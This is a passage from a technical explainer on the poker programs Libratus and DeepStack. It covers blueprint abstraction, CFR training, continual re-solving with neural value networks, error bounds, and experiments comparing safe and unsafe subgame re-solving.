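Most of the bet sizes are simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm picked them by looking at the bets that the best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition had made most often. For the first few actions of a hand, an optimization algorithm adjusted the sizes until no small change improved them. Brown and Sandholm also gave the opponent more sizes than Libratus, because Libratus can always choose a size it has prepared but has to round an opponent's bet if it hasn't prepared for that size. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that Libratus could balance about ten sizes, from a tenth of the pot to twenty times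 the pot, while people can manage only one or two, usually between half the pot and the whole pot.

The blueprint groups the 55 million combinations of cards on the turn into 2.5 million buckets, or about 22 to a bucket. On the river, it groups 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million buckets, or about 1,900 to a bucket. The river probably gets fewer buckets because far more betting sequences lead to it, and the blueprint needs a separate strategy for every bucket after each sequence.

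These buckets also leave out some of what happened earlier in the hand. Two hands of similar strength on the river may share a bucket even if one was strong on the flop and the other was weak. Researchers call this imperfect recall. It frees memory for finer distinctions between current hands, but CFR loses its usual guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

In each iteration, the training algorithm deals the cards at random and updates one player's regrets. It tries every action at that player's decisions, but at each of the opponent's decisions it samples one action from the opponent's current strategy. The players then swap roles.

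Much of this work goes into actions that are obviously bad, such as a large raise with a hopeless hand. Brown and Sandholm therefore changed the algorithm for roughly the second half of the training. If an action's regret $R$ is below a negative threshold $C$, the algorithm tries it only with probability

$$\frac{K}{K + C - R},$$

where $K$ is a positive constant. An action exactly at the threshold still gets tried every time. One whose regret is lower by $K$ gets tried half of the time, and one whose regret is lower by $9K$ gets tried a tenth of the time. The probability never falls below a fixed minimum. Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, the slides for his thesis, explains why an algorithm can't simply delete such actions. The opponent's strategy changes during training, so an action that looks terrible now may become useful later.

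Skipping bad actions made training about three times faster, which allowed Brown and Sandholm to solve a larger abstraction. It also reduced a problem with the buckets, which is that all the hands in a bucket share one strategy even though their best strategies may differ. Each update pulls the shared strategy towards what suits the hand being played. A sensible player would have folded some of these hands earlier. If the algorithm rarely tries the bad calls that keep them in play, they influence the shared strategy less, and it can fit the remaining hands better.

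Training ran on 196 nodes of Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. Each node had 128 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 25 terabytes. Splitting CFR over so many nodes is difficult because the machines would spend much of their time exchanging data. Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm had dealt with this for an earlier program, Tartanian7, in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*, by designing the abstraction so that the parts on different machines don't overlap.

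The demonstration paper that reports the number of nodes also describes the computing time in the most detail. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour.

| Use | Core hours |
|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | about 13 million |
| Blueprint | about 6 million |
| Nested subgame solving | about 3 million |
| Self-improver (described below) | about 3 million |
| Total | about 25 million |

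Six million core hours is almost 700 years on a single core. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, however, puts the work of developing Libratus's strategies at around 15 million core hours over two months, and Brown's slides put training at 3 million, at a cost of about $100,000. Part of the disagreement may come from how people count cores. Each node has 28 cores, but Libratus used only 14, so 6 million core hours reserved would be 3 million used. The cost of training fell quickly afterwards. Brown's slides give a figure of under $150 for Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player poker that also searches during play.

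### The cost of a fixed early strategy

Because Libratus plays the first two rounds from the blueprint, it has to round most off-tree bets in those rounds to sizes the blueprint includes. For example, if the blueprint has responses to opening raises to 250 and 300, and the opponent raises to 280, Libratus may treat this as a raise to 300. Its response and the opponent range it carries into the turn will then both be slightly wrong.

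The blueprint has many early bet sizes, so each error should be small. But a human opponent can look for the sizes that Libratus handles worst and use them repeatedly. The four professionals had twenty days to find such weaknesses, and in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Brown describes them as "studying and strategizing together throughout the event".

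Libratus used their bets to decide which parts of the blueprint to extend. Brown and Sandholm call this part of the program the self-improver. During the match, it worked as follows:

1. At the end of each day, count how often the four opponents together had used each bet size in the first betting round.
2. Favour sizes that were both common and far from anything in the blueprint, and pick three of them.
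3. Compute a strategy for the rest of the hand after each of these bets, in much the same way as in subgame solving.
4. In the morning, add every size whose solution has converged reasonably well. From then on, use the new strategy whenever an opponent makes that bet or one close to it.

Brown and Sandholm chose three bet sizes a day because the supercomputer could usually solve that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. The self-improver was in effect re-solving from the first betting round, which took too long for Libratus to do while an opponent waited. At three a day, it could add fewer than sixty sizes during the match.

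### Did Libratus exploit its opponents?

Although Libratus collects data on its opponents every day and changes its strategy overnight, its self-improver looks for holes in Libratus's own strategy, unlike programs that look for mistakes in the opponent's, according to the university news story *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017).

Brown and Sandholm say that Libratus, "to a first approximation", didn't exploit its opponents. Their bets determined which responses it computed, but it computed those responses to approximate an equilibrium. If the professionals often raised to 280, Libratus worked out how to play against a raise to 280 by anyone. It would have arrived at the same strategy against other players who favoured that size. Sandholm calls the improvements universal for this reason.

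This describes one of the two versions of the self-improver well. In that version, the game Libratus solves overnight gives the opponent a standard bet size as well as the new one. The opponent in the solution can then raise to 280 with some hands and use the standard size with others, as a real opponent might.

The other version leaves out the standard size, so the solver assumes that the opponent makes every bet at this point with the new size. Whether that is true depends on the particular opponent. If an opponent raised to 280 only with very strong hands, a response computed this way would call too often. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this version is riskier and could count as exploitative. To limit the risk, Libratus used the resulting strategy only when the opponent chose that size most of the time.

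On Reddit, Sandholm and Brown went further and said that Libratus "doesn't look at statistics of its opponent". Taken literally, this conflicts with their own paper, since both the choice of bets and the rule for the riskier version depend on how often opponents used each size. But they added that Libratus never looked at the opponents' cards, even those revealed at showdown, so it had no record of which hands the professionals bluffed with or folded. A program would need that record for most kinds of exploitation. The main paper doesn't measure how much either version of the self-improver contributed to the result.

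## How does DeepStack recompute its strategy at every decision?

DeepStack has no blueprint. At every decision in a hand, it computes a strategy for the rest of the hand, picks one action and discards the strategy. It keeps only two lists of numbers: its own range and a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold. There are 1,326 possible private hands, so the two lists contain at most 2,652 numbers.

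A gadget game needs the same two things: a range for the player who re-solves and an alternative payoff for each opposing hand. Moravčík and colleagues use a modified version of Resolve, in which the alternative payoffs come from DeepStack's previous solution. At the start of a hand, when there is no previous solution, DeepStack gives each of its own possible hands the same probability and gets the opponent's values by solving from the first decision, with the same shortcuts it uses later.

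### Carrying the two lists through a hand

DeepStack updates the lists by three rules:

1. After its own action, it replaces the opponent's values with those that its latest solution gives for the situation after that action. It updates its own range with Bayes' rule, using the probability with which each of its hands would have taken the action.
2. After new public cards, it replaces the opponent's values with those that its latest solution gives for these cards. It removes from its own range all hands that contain one of them.
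3. After an opponent's action, it changes nothing.

This example puts DeepStack in Libratus's seat in the earlier hand. Each player has put in 250 chips before the flop, which is the king of spades, the nine of diamonds and the four of clubs. To keep the example short, each player can hold only three hands. DeepStack is equally likely to have the king and jack of clubs, the ace of hearts and nine of clubs, or the eight and seven of hearts. The opponent may have the king and queen of diamonds, the eight and six of spades, or the three and two of diamonds. The opponent's values below are made up. Each is the number of chips the opponent can expect to win from that point on, including those already in the pot.

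| Event | DeepStack's range (K-J, A-9, 8-7) | Opponent's values (K-Q, 8-6, 3-2) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent checks on the flop | 33%, 33%, 33% | 410, 60, 20 |
| DeepStack bets 250 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 450, 10, 0 |
| The opponent calls | no change | no change |
| The turn is the seven of hearts | 60%, 40%, 0% | 700, 330, 30 |
| The opponent bets 750 | no change | no change |

After the check, DeepStack re-solves. Suppose the solution is to bet 250 with king-jack 90% of the time, with ace-nine 60% of the time and with eight-seven 30% of the time. DeepStack bets, then updates its range. Multiplying each hand's previous probability of 1/3 by its betting probability gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives the new range of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The solution also contains the value of each opposing hand when facing the bet. Three-two is now worth 0 because the opponent would fold it.

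The seven of hearts on the turn rules out one of DeepStack's three possible hands, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%. The flop solution covered every possible turn card, so it includes values for this one. The value of holding the eight and six rises from 10 to 330 because a five or a ten would now complete a straight and the pot is larger.

No solution so far contains a bet of 750. DeepStack still changes nothing. It builds a gadget game with 1,750 chips in the pot, in which the opponent can decline to enter for 700, 330 or 30 chips, depending on the hand. (The numbers match the Libratus example, where they had the same purpose.)

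DeepStack recomputes its strategy at every decision, but it doesn't adapt to its opponent. The same public cards and betting always lead to the same calculation, and so to the same probabilities for each hand.

### Why an opponent's bet needs no update

DeepStack's own range depends only on the cards and its own choices, so the opponent's bet can't affect it. The bet's effect on the opponent's values is less obvious, and Moravčík and colleagues prove a lemma about those values.

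Before the bet, a hand is worth as much to the opponent as the best action available with it. For the king and queen this is 700. Suppose DeepStack finds a response to the bet of 750 that lets the king and queen earn no more than 700. Checking or betting some other amount is worth what it was before, so the opponent's best choice with this hand is still worth 700. If the same is true for every hand, exploitability hasn't risen. In symbols, with $BV(I \cdot a)$ for what hand $I$ earns after action $a$ against DeepStack's strategy, the alternative payoff is

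$$w_I = \max_{a} BV(I \cdot a),$$

which doesn't depend on the action the opponent actually took. DeepStack therefore never has to treat a bet of 750 as a bet of 500 or 1,000, and it needs no action translation.

The opponent's bets are also the only events that may be missing from DeepStack's previous solution. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out that DeepStack makes only bets that are in its own tree and that each tree includes every public card that could come next.

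Burch (2017), who worked on the proof, calls these alternative payoffs pessimistic. Suppose the old solution did contain a bet of 750, and that making it with the three and two was a mistake that left the hand worth −20. Ordinary re-solving would hold the opponent to −20, but DeepStack allows up to 30, the value of the best action. DeepStack may therefore profit less from an opponent's mistakes than its previous strategy would have, but it does no worse against an opponent who makes none. In exchange, it stores only one value per hand instead of one for every combination of hand and action.

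As with Libratus, the stored values can be too low if the tree lacks the opponent's best bet. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) consider this harmless in practice as long as the tree contains a few good bet sizes.

### Stopping at the end of the round

Re-solving at every decision would take too long if each solution had to reach the end of the hand. Burch notes that a recursive version of CFR-D, the memory-saving algorithm described earlier, could fit no-limit hold'em on a modern computer but would not finish one iteration in a lifetime. Before the flop and on the flop, DeepStack therefore looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. A neural network, a function fitted to millions of examples, then estimates the value of the rest of the hand.

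Chess programs also estimate values at the end of their search, but a chess position has one value, whereas the value of a poker hand depends on both players' ranges. The simplified river game from the section on Libratus shows how much. Suppose the opponent can only check or bet the size of the pot, and let $p$ be the probability that the opponent's hand is the strong one. If $p$ is at most 2/3, the opponent should bet all the strong hands and half as many weak ones, which makes calling worth exactly nothing. The other player's hand then wins the pot only when the opponent checks, so in pots it is worth

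$$1 - p - \tfrac{p}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}p.$$

The hand is worth half the pot if $p$ is 1/3, a quarter if $p$ is 1/2 and nothing if $p$ is 2/3, even though the hand, public cards and pot are the same each time. How the opponent should bet also depends on what the first player might hold, so the network needs both players' ranges as input.

The value function has to output one value per hand for each player, because CFR updates the strategy of each hand separately. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games (2019)* proves that such a function can evaluate each public state separately, but that in general it can't divide the problem any further.

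The ranges at the end of the round depend on how the players bet during it, and CFR changes those strategies on every iteration. DeepStack therefore has to query the network again for every end point each time. One iteration works as follows:

1. Start with DeepStack's stored range. For the opponent, use a range that reflects how often each hand currently enters the gadget game.
2. Work down the tree. At each decision, multiply the range of the player who acts by the probability that each hand takes the action in question.
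3. Where the round ends and the hand goes on, give the network both ranges, the pot and the public cards, and read off both players' values. Where the hand is over, calculate the result from the rules.
4. Work back up the tree with these values and update the regret of every action for every hand.
5. Compare what each opposing hand earns by entering with its stored value. If it earns more by entering, make it enter more often in later iterations.

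After the last iteration, DeepStack averages the strategies and chooses an action for the cards it holds. It also averages the opponent's values, which it needs for the next re-solve. It leaves the early iterations out of both averages because they tend to be poor.

CFR still converges if the network gives the values of perfect play from the end of the lookahead onward. In effect, both players then have no regret in any situation beyond the lookahead, so only the regrets inside it have to shrink. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit (2025)* notes that these value functions take more computation to train and use because they depend on earlier play.

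### The networks

DeepStack uses one network for situations just after the flop and another for those just after the turn card, each with seven hidden layers of 500 units. The networks don't need the order of the bets, because the pot and the two ranges contain everything about the betting that matters for the rest of the hand. Even so, Burch counts about 10^18 combinations of bets and cards, and each can occur with any pair of ranges, so a table of the values would be too large to store.

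DeepStack simplifies the network's input by grouping the possible hands on each board into 1,000 clusters of similar hands and adding up the probabilities in each cluster. Zarick and colleagues, who built their own version of DeepStack, describe the input as 2,001 numbers: 1,000 for each player's range and one for the size of the pot relative to the stacks. The public cards affect the input only through the clusters. The network returns a value for each cluster as a fraction of the pot, and DeepStack assigns these values back to individual hands.

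The clusters are a form of card abstraction, but they do less harm here than in a blueprint because they only make the estimates at the end of the lookahead less precise. DeepStack can still play every hand differently before that point.

The last step corrects the estimates so that they are zero-sum. Because poker is a zero-sum game, the two players' average values, each weighted by that player's range, should sum to zero, but the network's raw outputs won't do so exactly. If the averages are 0.30 pots for one player and −0.26 for the other, they sum to 0.04, and DeepStack subtracts half of that, 0.02, from every value on both sides. The averages become 0.28 and −0.28. This correction is also part of the network during training.

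### Training

The training examples are random poker situations with solved values. The developers generated each one by choosing public cards, a pot size and two ranges. To make each range, they sorted the hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divided the probability between the halves at random, for example 30% and 70%. They repeated this within each half until they reached single hands.

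Many of these ranges would never occur between sensible players, but the network still has to give reasonable estimates for them because CFR starts from arbitrary strategies and passes through many strange ones before it converges.

The turn network was trained first, on ten million situations small enough to solve to the end of the hand. The solver ran 1,000 iterations of CFR+ on each and treated every card as distinct. To save time, it allowed players only to fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Solving all the situations took more than 175 years of processor time, or about 1.5 million core hours, on a cluster with 6,144 cores. Brown and Sandholm report about 6 million core hours for Libratus's blueprint, although the processors differed.

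For the flop network, the developers solved one million situations only as far as the turn card and used the finished turn network for the rest. Mistakes in the turn network therefore carry over into the flop network. Solving the situations took half a year of total computing time, spread over 20 graphics processors.

A third network estimates values at the end of the preflop round, before the flop is dealt. The developers trained it on ten million situations, averaging the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops for each one. It doesn't need to cluster hands because there are only 169 kinds of starting hand.

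Training each network took about two days on a single graphics processor. The table gives the Huber loss after training, both on the training examples and on others the developers had set aside. This loss grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, so the numbers are not simple averages of the errors.

| Network | Training situations | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples |
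|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 million | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Flop | 1 million | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Preflop (auxiliary) | 10 million | 0.000053 | 0.000055 |

The flop network's loss is four times higher on new examples than on its training examples, a typical sign of too little training data. Moravčík and colleagues point out that the losses may exaggerate the problem. A situation can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands, and the network may have learned a different equilibrium from the one the solver found.

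But this can't explain most of the flop network's loss. Zarick and colleagues trained a network of the same design on five million flop situations for their own program, Supremus, and its loss on new examples was only 0.011. They had also solved their examples more precisely and used a better turn network, so the larger number of examples may not fully explain the lower loss.

Adding layers helped up to about five, but the last two added little. Moravčík and colleagues suspect that larger networks would do better with more data.

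### What DeepStack considers in each round

The end of a round is a convenient place to stop the search because no bet is pending, so the network doesn't need a pending bet as an input. DeepStack also has to search at least this far because it needs values for every possible next card.

On the turn, DeepStack no longer uses a network and, like Libratus, solves to the end of the hand. To do this quickly, it groups the river hands into buckets, whereas Libratus keeps them all distinct. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that these buckets are the same clusters the networks use. The buckets affect only DeepStack's play on the turn and the values it carries forward. When it has to act on the river, it solves again with every hand distinct.

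The table shows the bets in each lookahead as multiples of the pot. Players can also fold, call or check, and go all-in.

| Round | CFR iterations (left out of the average) | DeepStack's bets now | Bets in reply | Later bets | Beyond the lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 1,000 (980) | ½, 1 | ½, 1, 2 | 1 | auxiliary and flop networks |
| Flop | 1,000 (500) | ½, 1 | 1 | 1 | turn network |
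| Turn | 1,000 (500) | ½, 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing, with river hands in buckets |
| River | 2,000 (1,000) | ½, 1, 2 | ½, 1, 2 | 1 | nothing |

The preflop round takes the most computation because any of 22,100 flops can follow each betting sequence that ends it. DeepStack uses the auxiliary network for the first 980 iterations, which replaces 22,100 queries with one. It evaluates every flop separately in the last 20 iterations because it needs values for whichever flop comes next. It also stores each preflop solution and reuses it when the same betting occurs in a later hand.

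Stopping at a depth of four actions reduces the game at the first decision from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Allowing only a few bet sizes reduces it further, to about 10^7.

### How many bet sizes are enough

Only the first column of bets limits what DeepStack can do next. DeepStack uses the rest of the tree to estimate the values of those first actions, so the developers tested how well trees with few bets estimate values. As a benchmark, they solved 100 random river situations with nine bet sizes and 4,000 iterations of CFR. They then solved the same situations with smaller sets of bets and 1,000 iterations. The error in the table is the sum of the differences from the benchmark over all hands, in mbb/hand.

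| Bets allowed (multiples of the pot) | Size of the tree | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, all-in | 48,000 | 64.8 |
| 1, all-in | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| ½, all-in | 100,000 | 58.2 |
| ½, 1, all-in | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| 1, 2, all-in | 204,000 | 27.7 |
| ½, 1, 2, all-in | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| minimum, ¼, ½, ¾, 1, 2, 3, 10, all-in | 555,000 | 18.1 |

A pot-sized bet and an all-in bet do nearly as well as all nine sizes, with a tree one ninth as large. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot or double-pot bet more than doubles the error. The last row uses the same bets as the benchmark but has an error of 18.1 because it ran for only a quarter of the iterations. Much of the error in the second row may therefore also come from stopping early rather than missing bets.

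Allowing more bet sizes doesn't always reduce the error. Adding a half-pot bet to the bets in the second row doubles the size of the tree and raises the error from 25.5 to 41.4. Moravčík and colleagues don't explain this, but it resembles the earlier finding that a finer abstraction can produce a worse strategy.

The test covers only the river, after all the cards have been dealt, and measures values. A program can estimate its opponent's values well with a pot-sized bet alone and still lose money by never making a larger bet itself. This may be why DeepStack has more options for its own next action than for later ones.

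The small trees allow DeepStack to run on one graphics card, an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080, while Libratus used 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game. In the matches against professionals, DeepStack took an average of 3.0 seconds per action, compared with 15.4 for the humans, some of whom were playing several games at once. It was slowest on the flop, at 5.9 seconds. It was fastest before the flop, at 0.2 seconds, because it could often reuse a stored solution there.

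### How errors add up

Every re-solve starts from values that an earlier, inexact solution produced, so we might expect the errors to grow out of control. Moravčík and colleagues prove that they don't. If the network's error is less than $\epsilon$ and each re-solve runs for $T$ iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the whole strategy is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The error $\epsilon$ is a total over all the opponent's hands, measured against whichever equilibrium of the remaining game fits the network's values best. The second term is the usual error of CFR after a limited number of iterations.

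A more detailed version shows what happens over $d$ re-solves, following the initial solve at the start of the hand. Exploitability is then at most

$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\epsilon,$$

with $k$ and $j$ again depending on the game and on where the lookahead stops. The first term has a factor of $d+1$ because there are $d+1$ solves, and each of them ends before it has fully converged. Each solve also relies on the network, which contributes $j\epsilon$ every time. The $d$ re-solves contribute up to $j\epsilon$ more each, because their alternative payoffs come from a solution that relied on the network too.

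With four re-solves, the limit is $5k/\sqrt{T} + 9j\epsilon$. Running four times as many iterations halves the first term, but only a better network can reduce the second.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of re-solves. Burch explains that the earlier analysis of CFR-D would have given a much worse limit, because the error could be multiplied by the number of opposing hands at each step. The new proof avoids this by limiting the total error over all hands instead of the error of each hand separately.

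Experiments on small games show the same two sources of error. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid tested continual re-solving with a one-step lookahead on Leduc hold'em and a pursuit game called Glasses. Runs of 10, 20 or 40 CFR iterations supplied the values in place of the network. More iterations in the lookahead reduced the strategy's exploitability down to a floor, and more accurate values lowered that floor.

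Continual re-solving doesn't depend on poker. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, define it for games in general and prove it correct. They also show that the error of a version that samples parts of the game shrinks with the square root of computing time.

But the theorem's bound is too loose to show how exploitable DeepStack is. In the proof in *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the constant $k$ is at least the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs times the number of decision points in the lookahead. For DeepStack, these are about 40,000 chips and 10^7. After 1,000 iterations, the first term alone is more than 10^10 chips, although nobody can lose more than 20,000 in a hand. The theorem shows that DeepStack's method would approach an equilibrium with ever better networks and ever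 more computation, but we need experiments to find out how close it gets in practice.

### Where DeepStack departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the lookahead contains every legal bet. DeepStack has to leave most of them out to play at a normal speed, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the guarantee. The missing bets restrict DeepStack's own choices and make the values it carries forward less accurate.

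DeepStack also carries forward self-play values instead of the best-response values that the theorem requires. A hand's self-play value is the average amount the simulated opponent won with it against DeepStack while CFR was still improving both players' strategies. It is usually a little lower than the best-response value because the simulated opponent doesn't play perfectly.

In early tests on smaller games, self-play values generally gave less exploitable strategies and better results against other programs than best-response values did. Moravčík and colleagues suggest this is because two errors partly cancel. Each inexact re-solve gives a perfect opponent slightly more than it should, which would raise best-response values from one re-solve to the next. Self-play values are too low, which offsets this rise.

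The choice of values made a large difference when Burch started from a poor strategy. The crude Leduc hold'em strategy from the earlier experiment was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving with best-response values reduced this to 0.288, and with self-play values to 0.143. Burch also proved that if the values used are too low by a total of $\delta$ over all hands, and none is too high, re-solving raises exploitability by at most $\delta$. When a strategy is already close to equilibrium, self-play and best-response values are nearly the same, so $\delta$ is small.

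The last departure concerns the opponent's range, which continual re-solving isn't supposed to need. In the gadget game, CFR has to discover which hands the opponent would bring into the subgame, and this can take many iterations. DeepStack speeds this up for its first action of each round, when the tree is largest, by using an estimate of the opponent's range from its last solution. How it does so depends on who acts first:

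- If the opponent has already acted in the round, DeepStack deals the opponent's hands in the gadget game from a mixture of 90% estimated range and 10% equal probabilities. The opponent can still decline to enter with any hand, so the method remains safe.
- If DeepStack acts first, it forces the opponent to enter 90% of the time, with a hand from the estimated range. The rest of the time, the opponent gets a random hand and can decline as usual. If the estimate is wrong, this can make the strategy more exploitable.

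Unsafe re-solving forces the opponent to enter the subgame every time, so forcing entry some of the time partly brings it back. Burch tested this on the same crude Leduc strategy, forcing entry with probabilities between 1% and 99%. Any probability from 1% to 90% made the re-solved strategy less exploitable than no forcing, with either kind of value. Forcing entry every time was worse than any of these. Burch's explanation is that even a little free choice can let the opponent enter with the hands that would punish a bad strategy, while forced entry pushes DeepStack to play well against hands the opponent would otherwise keep out.

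## How much does recomputing during play improve a strategy?

In 2017, Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of re-solving in two ways. They built small poker games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly, and they had versions of Libratus play full no-limit hold'em against the best earlier program.

Calculating the exact exploitability of a program that re-solves takes a lot of computation, because the best response depends on how the program would play in every subgame, including those that a given deal never reaches. Researchers have to re-solve all the subgames, combine the solutions into one strategy and calculate the best response to it, which is feasible only in a small game.

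### Three small games

Two of the games end after the flop and the third ends after the turn. The two flop games differ only in their betting. Before the flop, the small one has 9 betting sequences that leave the hand unfinished and the large one has 30. On the flop, the small one has 48 and the large one has 172. Players can use only the bet sizes in the blueprint, so no bet is off-tree.

The weakness of these blueprints is their card abstraction. They keep every hand distinct until the last round, then group the card combinations into buckets. When the last round is the flop, 1.3 million combinations go into 30,000 buckets (about 43 per bucket), and when it is the turn, 55 million go into 20,000 (about 2,800 per bucket). The program re-solves once, at the start of the last round, with every hand distinct. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in mbb/hand.

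| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe re-solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe re-solving reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. Unsafe re-solving reduced it even further in the small two-round game, but in the large one it made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

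### Why unsafe re-solving made play worse

As in Coin Toss, the unsafe solver assumes the blueprint's range for the opponent is correct, so it gains little by defending against hands that are rare in that range. A perfect opponent can bet differently before the flop and reach it with exactly those hands.

That explains how unsafe re-solving can fail, but not why it failed in only one of the three games. The quality of the blueprint may be the reason, but the evidence is mixed. In the large two-round game, Brown and Sandholm found that unsafe re-solving cut exploitability by 77% with both of the coarser blueprints they tested (200 and 2,000 buckets) and failed only with 30,000 buckets. Kubíček and colleagues later also found that unsafe re-solving got worse as the blueprint improved. In the small two-round game, however, it got better, cutting exploitability by 83% with 200 buckets, 89% with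 2,000 and 94% with 30,000.

Brown and Sandholm don't explain this beyond calling the method variable. This is a serious drawback in practice, because developers who can't calculate exploitability in the full game can't tell whether their own blueprint is one of the bad cases.

There is some evidence that the problem also occurs in full no-limit hold'em. The test described earlier re-solved river subgames for the program Nyx and compared the smallest margins, which show how the opponent's best-placed hand fares against the new strategy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the averages as 101 for Maxmargin, 9 for Resolve and −519 for unsafe re-solving. On average, the best-placed hand gained about five times as much from unsafe re-solving as the least that Maxmargin took from any hand. The test included only subgames with fewer than 1,000 betting sequences, and one poorly defended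 hand may not matter much if the opponent can rarely reach the river with it.

### What each refinement adds

The "safe" row in the table above uses Resolve with estimated values, gifts and random alternative payoffs. Brown and Sandholm's paper on subgame solving has fuller results that separate these refinements. The next table shows exploitability in mbb/hand for the large two-round game and the three-round game, with the number of buckets at the top of each column. The other paper prints the blueprint figure of 41.4 as 41.3.

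| Method | Two rounds, 200 | Two rounds, 2,000 | Two rounds, 30,000 | Three rounds, 200 | Three rounds, 2,000 | Three rounds, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 284 | 165 | 41.4 | 685 | 465 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 397 | 130 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Resolve | 180 | 102 | 23.1 | 455 | 322 | 252 |
| Maxmargin | 135 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 428 | 300 | 234 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 134 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 424 | 298 | 234 |
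| Reach-Maxmargin, undivided gifts | 130 | 66.8 | 16.4 | 333 | 229 | 176 |
| Resolve with estimates | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 121 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| The same, with random payoffs | 49.6 | 39.0 | 10.5 | 119 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| The same, with gifts as well | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.84 | 117 | 85.8 | 72.6 |
| The same, with undivided gifts | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.78 | 113 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

Resolve, Maxmargin and Reach-Maxmargin guarantee a strategy no worse than the blueprint, but they leave much of the error in place. Maxmargin cuts exploitability by 53% in the large two-round game, regardless of the number of buckets, and by about a third in the three-round game.

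Gifts improve Maxmargin only slightly, by at most 7% in the table, when the program divides them among the subgames as the theory requires. Giving each subgame the whole gift, as if no other subgame would use any of it, weakens the guarantee but lowers exploitability in every column, by up to a quarter. When a reviewer of their paper asked why the version with the weaker guarantee always seemed to do better, Brown and Sandholm attributed the difference to the wasteful division described earlier.

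Estimated values help far more when the blueprint is coarse. In the three-round game with 20,000 buckets, switching Resolve from best-response values to estimates lowers exploitability from 252 to 76.4. In the large two-round game, estimates cut the blueprint's exploitability by 81% with 200 buckets, 75% with 2,000 and only 27% with 30,000, where they do worse than both Maxmargin and Resolve with best-response values.

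A likely reason is that the strict methods are too conservative only when the blueprint is bad. If a perfect opponent can gain little against the blueprint, the best-response values are close to what the opponent should earn. Estimates still contain errors from the card abstraction, and Resolve enforces them as if they were exact. Random payoffs are meant to prevent this. They lower exploitability from 30.1 to 10.5 in this case, but raise it from 24.2 to 34.3 in the small two-round game with 30,000 buckets.

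In theory, estimates can leave a program worse off than its blueprint, but this didn't happen with any of the nine blueprints that Brown and Sandholm tested. The full combination, with gifts divided properly, also beat unsafe re-solving with six of the nine. Most of those wins were small, and with the finest blueprint for the small two-round game, unsafe re-solving was only a quarter as exploitable as the full combination. The main argument for the full combination over unsafe re-solving is that it never failed badly.

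None of these rows exactly describes what Libratus did in its match against professionals, where the payoffs weren't random and the first solve on the turn was unsafe.

### Solving before the cards are dealt

Where the subgame starts can matter as much as which method is used. *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, a workshop paper by Brown and Sandholm, reports an earlier version of the two-round experiment in which the subgame started after the preflop betting but before the flop cards. The paper's figures are at a tenth of the later scale, so the table converts them. All the results are for 30,000 buckets.

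| Method | Small game, before the flop cards | Small game, after them | Large game, before the flop cards | Large game, after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5.51 | 5.51 | 397 | 397 |
| Resolve | 81.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 9.36 | 43.4 | 6.12 | 19.5 |

Starting earlier cuts Maxmargin's exploitability by a factor of three to five, to below that of the full combination in the previous table. This is probably because each opposing hand then has one limit across all flops, so the solver can let it earn more on one flop if it earns less on another. Solving after the flop is dealt sets a separate limit for each flop. Resolve gets worse, perhaps because looser limits admit more bad solutions and Resolve does nothing to avoid them. Unsafe re-solving sets no limits, so its results don't change.

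A subgame that starts before the flop includes all 1,755 distinct flops. A program that has to answer within seconds usually can't solve a subgame that large, and Libratus waits until it has seen the turn card before solving one.

### A bet missing from the tree

The experiments so far tested only card abstraction. To test off-tree bets, Brown and Sandholm used another version of the two-round game that treats every hand as distinct in both rounds. Players can bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, at most once before the flop and three times on the flop. The tested program's betting abstraction includes only the half-pot and pot-sized bets, but its opponent can use all three.

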